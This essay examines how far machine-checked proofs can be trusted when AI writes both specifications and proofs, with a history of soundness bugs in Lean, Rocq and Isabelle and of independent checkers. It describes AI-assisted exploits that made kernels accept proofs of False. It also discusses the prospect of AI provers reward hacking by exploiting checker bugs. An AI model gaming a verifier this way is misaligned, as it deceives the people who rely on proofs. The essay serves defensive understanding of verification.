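# Who Checks the Checker When AI Writes Both the Specification and the Proof

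## What does a machine-checked proof ask us to trust?

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in a formal language, with enough detail that a computer program can confirm every step. Mathematicians use such proofs for theorems whose proofs are too long or intricate for human referees to check. Engineers use them to show that software does what it should, which is called formal verification. Over the decades, they have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack. Until recently, specialists wrote these proofs by hand, very slowly. AI systems now write them, often along with the program and the formal statement of what the program should do, and some of the results run to millions of lines.

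The checker confirms only that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. Anyone who relies on the result needs other reasons to be confident in it. A very small example shows what those reasons are.

### Sorting a list

Insertion sort is a simple program for sorting a list of whole numbers. It sets the first number aside, sorts the others, then puts that number back just before the first element that is at least as large.

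The specification is the formal statement of what the program must do. For sorting it has two halves. For every list xs,

- sort(xs) is in non-decreasing order, and
- sort(xs) is a rearrangement of xs: the same numbers, each occurring as often as before.

Neither half of the specification is enough alone. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies the ordering half, since an empty list has nothing out of order, and one that returns its input unchanged satisfies the rearrangement half. The course notes *Specifications in Practice* give this specification with a program and a full proof. Their English commentary, which no proof checker covers, claims that returning the empty list would satisfy the rearrangement half, which is false for any input with a number in it. The formal definition a few lines later is correct.

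The proof needs four lemmas. The first two are that inserting a number into a list adds that number and otherwise leaves the contents unchanged, and that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered. The other two extend these facts to the whole sort by induction on the list. A final line combines the last two lemmas into the specification.

People and AI systems write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that checks them mechanically. The kernel is the part of the program that decides whether to accept a proof. Every proof also starts from axioms, which the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and users can declare more, including false ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the keyword "sorry", which lets users skip an unfinished proof, also adds an axiom, so a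 command that lists a theorem's axioms will reveal it.

An SMT solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, automatically searches for values that satisfy a formula about numbers and data structures. To prove a claim, the user gives the solver the claim's negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the claim holds. The sorting proof contains a step from "x ≤ h is false" to "h ≤ x", and a solver can prove steps like this immediately. Some verification tools accept the solver's answer without a kernel to check it.

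### From source text to kernel

What an author types into Lean is closer to a set of instructions, such as "split into two cases and simplify", than to a complete proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean turns these instructions into a proof. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then expands the notation, fills in everything the author left implicit, and runs the tactics, which are small programs that construct pieces of proof. Its output is an explicit proof in Lean's core language, usually much longer than the source. The core language has no general recursion, so the elaborator also rewrites recursive functions like insertion sort using a few primitive forms of recursion. This rewriting succeeds only for functions that finish on every input, so it also proves that the sort terminates.

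The kernel checks the result. In Lean, a statement is a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof object and compares it with the statement that the author claims to have proved. If they match, Lean records the theorem as proved. A bug in a tactic therefore does little harm, because the kernel rejects the broken object it produces. For the same reason, we don't have to trust the elaborator to translate the proof correctly. But the elaborator also translates the theorem's statement, and if it gets that wrong, the kernel can accept a valid proof of a different statement.

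This division of labour works because finding a proof and checking one are such different problems. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, put the difference in terms of computability. No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists. Whether a given object is a proof of a given statement is decidable, because a program only has to go through it and confirm that each step follows one of a small number of rules. (Lean is slightly untidy here. Someone can construct an input on which its type checker never finishes, though the result is then a missing verdict, which does no damage to soundness.)

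*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports how volunteers settled all 22,028,942 possible implications between 4,694 simple algebraic laws. No algorithm can decide in every case whether one such law implies another. The contributors used hand-written arguments, brute-force search and automated provers, and the hardest single case took months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Nobody had to judge whether a contributor or a tool was reliable, because every result had to pass the same checker.

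This principle is called the de Bruijn criterion, after N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system of 1968 was the first of its kind. A proof assistant satisfies the criterion if it allows, in Barendregt and Wiedijk's words, "independent checking by a small program". The proof may fill many megabytes, but the checking program is short enough for a logician to inspect. A sceptic who distrusts the proof assistant, the tactics and the author can write and run their own checker.

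### Two ways to guard a kernel

Lean and Rocq meet the criterion directly, by constructing the complete low-level proof as an object that a user can store and export. These objects can take up a lot of memory. Robin Milner ran into this problem in 1972 with Stanford LCF, on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte, and he found a way to avoid storing proofs in its successor, Edinburgh LCF.

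*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) describes the LCF approach, in which the proof assistant's programming language has a protected data type for theorems. The only predefined values of that type are axioms, and the only operations that produce new values are the rules of inference. A tactic can perform any computation, but any theorem it produces must result from a chain of valid inferences, because the language's type checker allows no other way to create one. The system performs each step and then discards it. Michael Gordon, who worked on LCF, compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants still work this way.

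Critics of the LCF design object that a sceptic must trust the kernel outright, since it leaves no certificate for another program to check. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* concedes the point about certificates, but a later post on the same blog, *"Why don't you use dependent types?"* (2025), calls proof objects "completely unnecessary and a huge waste of space". That seems about right for colleagues who trust one another's intentions, but it is less convincing when the recipient has no reason to trust the proof's author. The recipient can recheck an Isabelle development only by running the author's own script inside Isabelle, whereas an exported Lean proof is plain data for any checker. This advantage depends on somebody exporting the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own checker, points out that users who skip that step also trust the parser, the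 elaborator and the rest of Lean outside the kernel.

### Five links

Suppose, then, that a proof has passed. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separates two questions that people tend to run together. "Is it a theorem?" is a formal question, and a machine can answer it. "What theorem is it?" asks whether the formal statement carries the informal meaning that somebody claims for it, and no machine can settle that, because one side of the comparison is not formal. For software there is more to ask, since a program has to run somewhere. The claim that a program is safe because it has a machine-checked proof holds only if all of the following do:

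1. The specification says what its users mean.
2. The formal model matches the real system.
3. The statement proved is that specification, with no added assumptions.
4. The checker is sound, so that it accepts no false statement.
5. The compiler, the runtime and the hardware behave.

The kernel's approval presupposes a sound checker and is silent about most of the rest.

The textbook chapter *Insertion Sort* defines "sorted" in two ways, even though the specification for sorting looks safe enough. One definition compares neighbours, the other compares any two positions in the list, and the student has to prove that the two agree. Their agreement raises confidence in the specification, but the chapter warns that "you can't prove that you have the right specification". The specification also leaves out speed, so an extremely slow sort would satisfy it.

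We also have to trust that the model matches the real system. The theorem concerns lists of whole numbers of any size, while a production system may sort fixed-width integers in an array that other code can overwrite. Pollack holds that a proof about hardware or software always refers to some model of the physical world, and that no model is complete. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* makes a sharper complaint that computer security researchers have often formalised protocols in dubious ways that favoured the result they wanted.

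Added assumptions can be as crude as an extra axiom or a leftover "sorry", but they can also be hard to see. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that someone writing a proof may redefine something deep in the dependencies, where no referee will look, or use Unicode characters that resemble familiar ones. If a file redefines "ordered" so that every list counts as ordered, the final theorem about sorting reads the same as before, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

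Checkers, for their part, are programs, and soundness bugs have turned up in several of them.

The compiler matters because in Lean it does not receive the same text as the kernel. The kernel gets the sorting function after its translation into primitive schemes, while the compiler gets the version with the recursion intact. A library author can also tell the compiler to substitute faster code for a function, and the user has to trust that the two agree. Mario Carneiro, whose 2019 thesis describes Lean's type theory, listed what the user of a compiled Lean program relies on, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces his list. It includes those substitutions, the Lean compiler, the C compiler that runs after it, the operating system, the hardware and the absence of cosmic rays.

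Proofs in pure mathematics require less trust. A theorem about prime numbers doesn't describe a physical system, so we don't have to trust a model of one. Nobody needs to run the theorem either, so the hardware matters only while the checker is running. Pollack thought it unlikely that a fault in the computing platform would make a checker accept a wrong proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would accept the same wrong proof.

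### What cheap proofs change

None of this is new, but for decades it hardly mattered outside a small field because proofs took too much work for most people. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the standard example of the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about half a working day per line of C. Kleppmann argued that AI would remove most of that work. On this argument, a hallucinated proof does no harm because the checker rejects it and the language model tries again. People could then stop reading AI-written code, much as they stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce, and the hard part would be defining the specification.

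The forecast about cost has held up well. In February, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) described a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic had built with AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000, and said that AI could not yet prove it correct. By October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

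Kleppmann described the checker as a small program "that is itself verified", but Lean's official kernel is an ordinary C++ program. This mattered little while most proof authors were academics with a reputation to lose. The Lean Language Reference now distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit a bug. As a precaution, it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. According to *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without instructions to do so. But Breitner also reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026.

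A proof can now be too long for people to check by reading it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory, as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line every second without sleeping would take more than six months. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day without reading every line. They could do this because experts had already written and vetted the specification, a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The communities only had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was that same statement and that the proof was valid.

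Most software has no equivalent of that statement in Mathlib. In the arrangement that the talk *Provably Safe AI* calls "vericoding", a human fills this gap by writing the specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and the human runs a small checker at the end. Sources disagree about how much work this leaves the human. Kleppmann expects writing a specification to be vastly easier than writing a proof. Cadar and Roychoudhury (2025), in *AI for Program Verification*, count it among the most expensive and difficult stages, because a large system needs a specification for each of its units as well as one for the whole. The answer depends partly on how the unit specifications are used. If they are only intermediate steps in the proof for the whole system, the checker confirms that they fit together, and a person needs to read only the top-level statement, the definitions under it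 and the assumptions. If somebody relies on a unit's specification directly, a person has to read that one too.

Cadar and Roychoudhury propose to have AI agents write the specifications too. The agents would infer what each function should do from the code, its documentation and the developers' discussions, in a loop with the search for proofs. People already work much like this. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. With a couple of short prompts, Cherny had the model Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification, accept that the bugs were real. They deny that such a run can show whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and Opus 5.5 had written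 those as well.

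## How often have proof assistants accepted false proofs?

A proof is also only as reliable as the checker that accepted it. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle have each accepted a proof of False, meaning a contradiction, at some point. That is much worse than accepting one wrong theorem, because every statement follows from a contradiction. With such a proof, anyone can add a line or two and "prove" the Riemann hypothesis or the safety of any program.

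### Where the bugs have been

Rocq has the most complete public record. Its developers maintain a file of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0, which came out in 2004, when the system was still called Coq. By version 8.20, the file had grown to more than 800 lines. Before AI systems also began looking for bugs, the file gained about one soundness bug a year.

Mistakes in the logic itself seem to be the rarest. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described one in Isabelle in 2015. Isabelle lets users create a new type by stating which existing values belong to it, and declare a constant before defining it. Suppose a user creates a type T whose members are "true" and the value of a constant c, and then defines c as the claim that T has at least two different members. If c is true, T contains only "true", so it has one member and c is false. If c is false, T contains both truth values,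 so c is true. Isabelle already rejected constants that were defined in terms of themselves, but its check missed circular definitions that ran through a type. The developers later extended the check.

More often the rule is sound and the code that applies it is wrong. Rocq's kernel, for example, has to reject recursive functions that never finish. If it accepted a function defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1, some number would equal its own successor, and 0 = 1 would follow. The kernel therefore requires every recursive call to receive a structurally smaller argument, such as the tail of a list. VulnCheck's *rocq prover before guard checker accepts non terminating fixpoint*, an entry in a security company's database, describes how this check failed from Coq 8.20 until Rocq 9.2.0. Part of the check identifies parameters that stay the same in every recursive call, because whatever the kernel has established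 about their size remains valid. The code looked only at calls that a function makes to itself, so when two functions called each other and neither called itself, it classified every parameter as unchanging. A parameter could then grow with each round of calls while the kernel still treated it as a piece of the original argument. The resulting proof of False uses no extra axioms, and Print Assumptions, the Rocq command that lists what a theorem depends on, shows nothing unusual.

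The kernel also has to keep types from containing themselves, because that would allow a paradox similar to Russell's. It assigns types to numbered levels, called universes, and compares the levels as it checks a proof. Coq's virtual machine, which the kernel uses for fast computation, mishandled these levels from Coq 8.5 until the developers fixed it in 8.7.2, about two years later.

Some false proofs reach the user without any error in the kernel. Rocq lets users turn off the universe check and records that they did so, but VulnCheck's *coq and rocq prover print assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* describes a way to lose the record. A module that takes another module as input can copy part of it, and the copy doesn't record the unsafe setting. Someone can therefore prove False in the input module, copy the proof this way, and get a clean report from Print Assumptions. Rocq's standalone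 checker, coqchk, does reject the compiled file. The developers list the bug as unfixed and rate the risk as moderate for people who don't run coqchk.

Lean had a similar problem with compiled code. A Lean user can settle a claim by compiling it and running the result, which requires trusting the compiler too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security firm found in a function for cutting up strings while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. For a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole original string. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory error within about three hours and removed the remaining disagreement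 five days after the report. This bug was much easier to notice than the one in Print Assumptions, because the theorem's list of axioms contained an extra entry for the compiled evaluation.

### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin tested how quickly an AI model could add to this record. Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in several checkers, with about 72 hours of compute and some hints from experts. The model found seven in Rocq, which would have taken about seven years at the old rate. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but it found two in nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in lean4lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean.

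The counts of seven for Rocq and none for Lean don't measure the same thing. Rocq's kernel does some jobs that Lean's does not. For instance, it checks that recursive functions terminate, which Lean leaves to the elaborator, so the bug with the two functions has no direct counterpart in Lean's kernel. Anyone who attacks Rocq can also start from 800 lines of notes on where earlier bugs were. The hints make the comparison harder too, because each count partly reflects how well the experts knew that system's weak spots.

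A search can also find nothing because the searcher isn't skilled enough. Within five months, people using newer models had found several ways to make Lean's official kernel accept False, and most of the faulty code was presumably already there in March.

### The Lean bug hunt

Patrick Hulin found the first of the summer's bugs with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July (Lean, 2026). Six days later they released Lean 4.32.2, which fixed the bug that had allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then looked for more bugs with an AI model that specialised in cybersecurity, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026). Selsam's first batch of findings led to six corrections. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 list three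 of these as fixes for soundness bugs and one as a fix for a possible soundness bug. The other two tightened code that had no known exploit.

Selsam later found three more ways to prove False, this time using OpenAI's internal models. The developers blocked them in a patch release, Lean 4.33.1, on 21 August. By then they had fixed eight confirmed soundness defects in thirty days.

| Fixed | Defect | Does the false proof survive export? |
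|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel did not reject leftover variables in one kind of declaration | No |
| 28 July | Some arguments in nested data types escaped checking (the Collatz bug) | Yes |
| 10 August | A flaw in the module system | No |
| 10 August | The kernel overlooked that some universe levels simplify to the level of propositions | Yes |
| 10 August | Names in a proof could clash with names that the kernel generates for nested data types | No |
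| 21 August | The result of an equality test depended on earlier tests | Yes |
| 21 August | The kernel treated some doubtful types as "not a proposition" | Yes |
| 21 August | A counter in the runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | Apparently yes |

The last column matters most to someone who receives a proof from a stranger. A Lean file can contain tactics and other metaprograms, which run in the same process as the kernel and can send it declarations directly, bypassing the checks applied to ordinary source text. The developers therefore recommend checking possibly dishonest proofs with a tool called comparator, which works on the exported proof, separately from the author's code. Three of the eight defects could be exploited only by hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and they did not affect comparator. According to the notes for 4.32.1, such code could already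 get a bad proof accepted by cruder means, so the bug described there did not give an attacker any new ability.

The other five are more serious because the official kernel accepted the malformed declaration even in a clean process. An attacker may still need a metaprogram to construct the declaration, since Lean's front end would not produce it, but the declaration then exists as plain data. For the three defects of 21 August, this classification is partly inferred from two facts. The notes for Lean 4.34.0, the next regular release, warn about these defects for proofs from untrusted sources, and testers also tried the exploits for the first two on nanoda, which reads exported proofs.

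The equality bug shows how subtle these mistakes can be. To check a proof, the kernel must repeatedly decide whether two expressions are equal by computation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Lean's test never returns "yes" for unequal expressions, but it sometimes returns "no" for equal ones. It can therefore return "yes" for a and b, "yes" for b and c, and "no" for a and c. To save time, the kernel saved successful comparisons by merging equal expressions into groups. Once it had compared a with b and b with c, all three were in one group, and the test now returned "yes" for a and c too. That answer was mathematically correct, but it meant the same question could get different answers at different times. A crafted input exploited this to make the kernel generate an induction rule whose stated type disagreed with how the rule computes, which made it possible to prove False. The kernel now records each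 pair of expressions separately. An OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits from this bug, and nanoda caught both.

The bug about propositions involved a basic rule of Lean's logic, that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Lean therefore forbids extracting data from a proof, because if one proof contained the number 0 and another contained 1, their equality would give 0 = 1. To enforce this ban, the kernel has to recognise propositions, which it did by simplifying a term's type and checking the result. When the simplification got stuck, the kernel should have rejected the term, but it treated the term as not being a proposition and skipped the ban. Nanoda also accepted this false proof, although the developers believe that lean4lean would not have. The first fix missed a copy of the faulty check in another file, which had to be fixed separately.

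The memory bug was in Lean's runtime, not its logic. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when it is no longer needed. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could overflow the 32-bit counter, causing the runtime to free memory still in use, and could exploit this error to produce a proof of False. Checkers that don't run on Lean's runtime were safe. The same patch release replaced GMP, the library that handles very large numbers, in Lean's portable Linux builds, because older versions contain bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Arithmetic had already caused a soundness bug in Lean in 2022.

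De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about the whole bug hunt. Version 4.34.0 added several defences, including a check on the induction rules that the kernel generates, which it had previously accepted without rechecking. By October, de Moura was describing AI agents as "very effective at finding vulnerabilities in our software", including the kernel, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Security companies had also begun to treat soundness bugs as vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) is the entry for the Collatz bug, which has its own number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

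### Is there too much in the kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks bugs like these follow from the decision to build rules for data types and recursion into the kernel, as Lean and Rocq do. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison of postulating what we want to theft and deriving it to honest toil. Systems in the HOL family, including HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, start with a little logic and a simple theory of functions, and derive the rest.

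The derivations are laborious. To define lists, for example, the system turns the description "the empty list, or an element followed by a list" into an operation on sets, proves that the operation is monotone, and takes the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. For a recursive function, it proves that a function with the required equations exists, by induction along an ordering in which nothing can decrease forever. The code that does this is outside the kernel. If it contains a mistake, the derivation fails, and the user gets an error message instead of a contradiction.

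Paulson wrote this on 30 July, when he had heard only rumours about the cause of the Collatz bug, and evidence from the following weeks mostly supported him. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists kernel tasks that include checking data type declarations, generating their induction rules, and optionally using shortcuts for numbers and strings. At least four of the eight defects involved data types or the rules for taking values out of them. Paulson also attributes a number of Rocq's soundness bugs to pattern matching and recursive functions in the kernel, where the termination bug also occurred.

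But a smaller kernel would not have prevented all eight. Any kernel can lack a check for leftover variables, and any kernel runs on some runtime that may corrupt memory. Isabelle's circular definitions are also a problem for Paulson's argument. Relying on definitions is safe only if they can't introduce contradictions, so the code that checks them belongs to the trusted base even when the basic inference rules are few and simple.

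De Moura's postmortem appeared two days after Paulson's post. In it, he responds to people who wanted Lean to restrict metaprogramming, rather than to Paulson directly, and calls the idea "misguided". A restriction in the front end gives no protection, because an attacker can write compiled files directly or modify memory. The kernel has to reject bad declarations by itself, in its own process, and de Moura counts this separation among the main advantages of storing proofs as objects. He also stresses that the Collatz bug was in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory. Paulson could accept that and still object that a theory with so much built in is harder to implement correctly.

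Paulson seems to be right about where the bugs come from, but that doesn't necessarily make an Isabelle proof safer than a Lean proof to accept from an unknown AI system. Lean's developers could treat three of the summer's bugs as minor because comparator keeps hostile code away from the kernel. Isabelle has no such separation, since its users have to run the author's script to recheck a proof. Paulson's post is about preventing mistakes, and its argument is strong when authors are honest.

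Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura's postmortem describes several, since nanoda caught everything in Selsam's first batch. But those were deliberate tests, and none involved a theorem that anyone was relying on.

### What the counts can show

For soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, and says that Isabelle has had more bugs than those two but "definitely far fewer than certain other systems". This is a plausible reading of the historical record, but a much weaker prediction of what a determined attacker would find. Rocq went from about one bug a year to seven in one experiment, and Lean went from none in that experiment to eight in thirty days. The counts rose because somebody had started to look, with tools that could read the whole source code and try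 thousands of inputs, not because the kernels had become worse. Searching HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle just as intensively would be more informative than any comparison of their past records.

Heavy use is also weaker evidence of soundness than it appears. In June, a slide deck from Lean reported more than 250,000 unique installations and more than 9,000 GitHub repositories that depend on the system. With that many users, someone will soon find a bug that ordinary proofs can trigger, but a bug that requires a malformed declaration or billions of references to one object can survive for years because users will almost never trigger it by accident. A long public list of bugs may be a good sign, because it can mean that developers search hard and publish what they find.

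The number of bugs in a proof checker is a poor guide to how likely a particular theorem is to be false, which is what someone relying on its proof wants to know. For proofs written in good faith, the risk from the kernel looks very small. The notes for Lean 4.34.0 describe the last three defects as irrelevant to a development that only processes its own code. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists formalised theorems including the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem. None of the eight Lean bugs was discovered because a theorem of that kind had turned out to be false.

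Direct comparisons with unchecked mathematics are harder to find. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them came with some Lean code. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, all of them without Lean code. This is only weak evidence that checking helps. If retractions had nothing to do with Lean, three independent ones would all fall in the group without Lean code about one time in six, and these three may share a single mistake.

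The estimate for honest proofs doesn't carry over to an AI system trained to get proofs accepted. Such a system searches among everything the kernel accepts, which includes proofs of false statements as long as a soundness bug remains. Xena notes that some people already dismiss Lean verification on these grounds, because they expect AI systems to "reward hack", which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. Breitner reports that no agent has yet been seen attacking Lean without instructions. This is reassuring about the models of 2026, but the kernel did not enforce that behaviour. When Stérin's search of the official kernel found nothing, a better searcher could probably still have proved any statement, true or false.

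## Does a second, independent checker solve the problem?

Running every proof through a second checker that somebody else wrote reduces the chance of accepting a false one, because two programmers are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. But two checkers can accept the same false proof without sharing a mistake. This happened in July 2026 with Lean's official kernel and nanoda, its main independent checker.

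### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, written with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry" and depended on no axioms, and both checkers accepted it.

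Kumar doesn't seem to have meant to deceive anyone for long. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, the proof was a cheeky way to launch a company that uses Candle, a verified checker Kumar co-wrote, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheat. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug. De Moura and colleagues pushed a fix one hour later.

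The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its values. It is nested if one of those ways uses the type being defined inside another data type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. To check the tree definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an equivalent auxiliary type.

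The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* explains how this replacement can drop an argument before the kernel checks it. If the wrapper takes an extra argument b that its values don't use, the auxiliary type doesn't mention b. The kernel checked only the auxiliary type, so an author could put nonsense in b without the kernel rejecting it. Lean's front end does check b, but the exploit used a metaprogram to bypass that check.

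In the Collatz proof, b contained a malformed projection. A projection takes one field out of a record. This one was meant for records of type C but was given a record of an unrelated type, W. An engineered collision between hashes, the short fingerprints a checker uses to compare expressions quickly, helped disguise the mismatch. Because data of one type passed as data of another, the rest of the file could derive a contradiction.

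Nanoda did inspect b, but because of a bug of its own, it did not check that the type named in a projection matched the type of the record. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report. The Collatz proof passed a version of nanoda that was a week old, and the newest version would probably have rejected it.

In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Lean's own rechecking tool, leanchecker, also accepted the proof, because it runs the official kernel again. Brossard concluded that independent rechecking had not been enough against this flaw. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since the exploit needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both checkers. Staying current can be difficult, as Brossard's advisory shows. It stated on 2 August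 that no stable release contained the fix, although Lean 4.32.2 had included it since 28 July.

De Moura's postmortem doesn't name the AI model or describe Kumar's instructions to it, so it is unclear whether the model found the kernel bug or only helped exploit a bug that Kumar had found. No one seems to know how the proof came to target a nanoda bug that had just become public. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same few weeks because models had become strong enough to find them. The kernel bug that Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was fixed on 22 July, fits Breitner's explanation, but doesn't rule out that Kumar's model had seen the report.

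### How independent checking works

The second checker reads a text file instead of the author's Lean source. An export tool writes the theorem, its proof and everything they depend on to this file, giving each piece of every expression its own numbered entry. These files are long. The one for the fact that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1 has 572 lines.

Nanoda reads such files and can restrict which axioms a proof may use. Bailey wrote it with support from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Nanoda checks Mathlib in about half the computing time the official kernel needs, partly because, as Bailey put it, "It only has to do this one thing".

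Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for such checkers, in January 2026. It runs each checker on valid proofs that it must accept and invalid ones that it must reject. Some further tests cover corner cases where either answer is acceptable. By late February the Arena had five checkers. On 28 November it had 36, including two builds of the official kernel, with 97 must-reject tests, 150 must-accept tests and 30 undecided ones. All of Mathlib is one of the must-accept tests, and the Collatz exploit is one of the must-reject tests. Fifteen checkers, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Twelve accepted none but failed to give a verdict on some. The other nine accepted at least one. (Nanoda's score is slightly generous, because the Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the site counts any failure of that program as a rejection.)

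Ordinary users can now run this kind of check with one command. Since version 4.35.0, released in October, "lake check" exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel, in a sandbox and away from the author's code. According to de Moura, "lake check --paranoid" adds nanoda, lean4lean and two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron, which come with correctness proofs. It also runs a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

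Size is the main practical limit. De Moura writes that the current approach doesn't scale to the largest developments, such as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (over 13 million lines) or a repository for the Courtade–Kumar theorem (over 50 million). The developers want a more compact export format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

### One in ten thousand?

Suppose that each of two checkers accepts a given false proof with probability 0.01. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. More generally, the probability is

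P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did).

If the two checkers are independent, the last factor is still 0.01. It is larger if an error by the first makes an error by the second more likely.

Engineers had already made the same assumption about ordinary software. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system follows the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Each program had to pass its own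 set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent (the paper's test statistic implies about 126). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs. A program from California failed on all 323, though it failed on fewer than one in a thousand inputs overall.

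The specification had already been used in an earlier experiment and carefully revised, so it didn't cause the errors. In one part of the task, a program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student checked whether the angle between them was 0 degrees and forgot that it could also be 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

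The same effect would make the calculation wrong for proof checkers. Suppose that 5% of false proofs are subtle, that each checker accepts a subtle one with probability 0.2, and that neither accepts any other false proof. Each checker then accepts 1% of false proofs overall. But both accept a false proof with probability 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002, which is twenty times the 0.0001 expected if their errors were independent overall, even if the checkers share no code and make unrelated errors on each subtle proof.

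The Arena's results show a similar pattern. In its table of 28 November, checkers wrongly accepted an invalid proof 29 times in 3,492 attempts, or 0.8%, which is close to the 1% in the example. If each checker's errors were scattered at random over the tests, there would be about four cases of two checkers accepting the same invalid proof. There were 29 such cases, because the errors fell on only 14 of the 97 tests, and six checkers accepted the same invalid proof. This is only rough evidence, since some tests are variants of others, as are some checkers.

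Two checkers that share code are more likely to accept the same false proof. The Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel and "likely shares some implementation bugs with it". The Collatz bug was one of these, because lean4lean's treatment of inductive types is a port of the official version. For that bug the last factor in the formula was 1, so lean4lean added no protection. If half of each checker's errors came from shared faults, the probability that both accept a false proof would be about 0.005, fifty times what it would be if their errors were independent.

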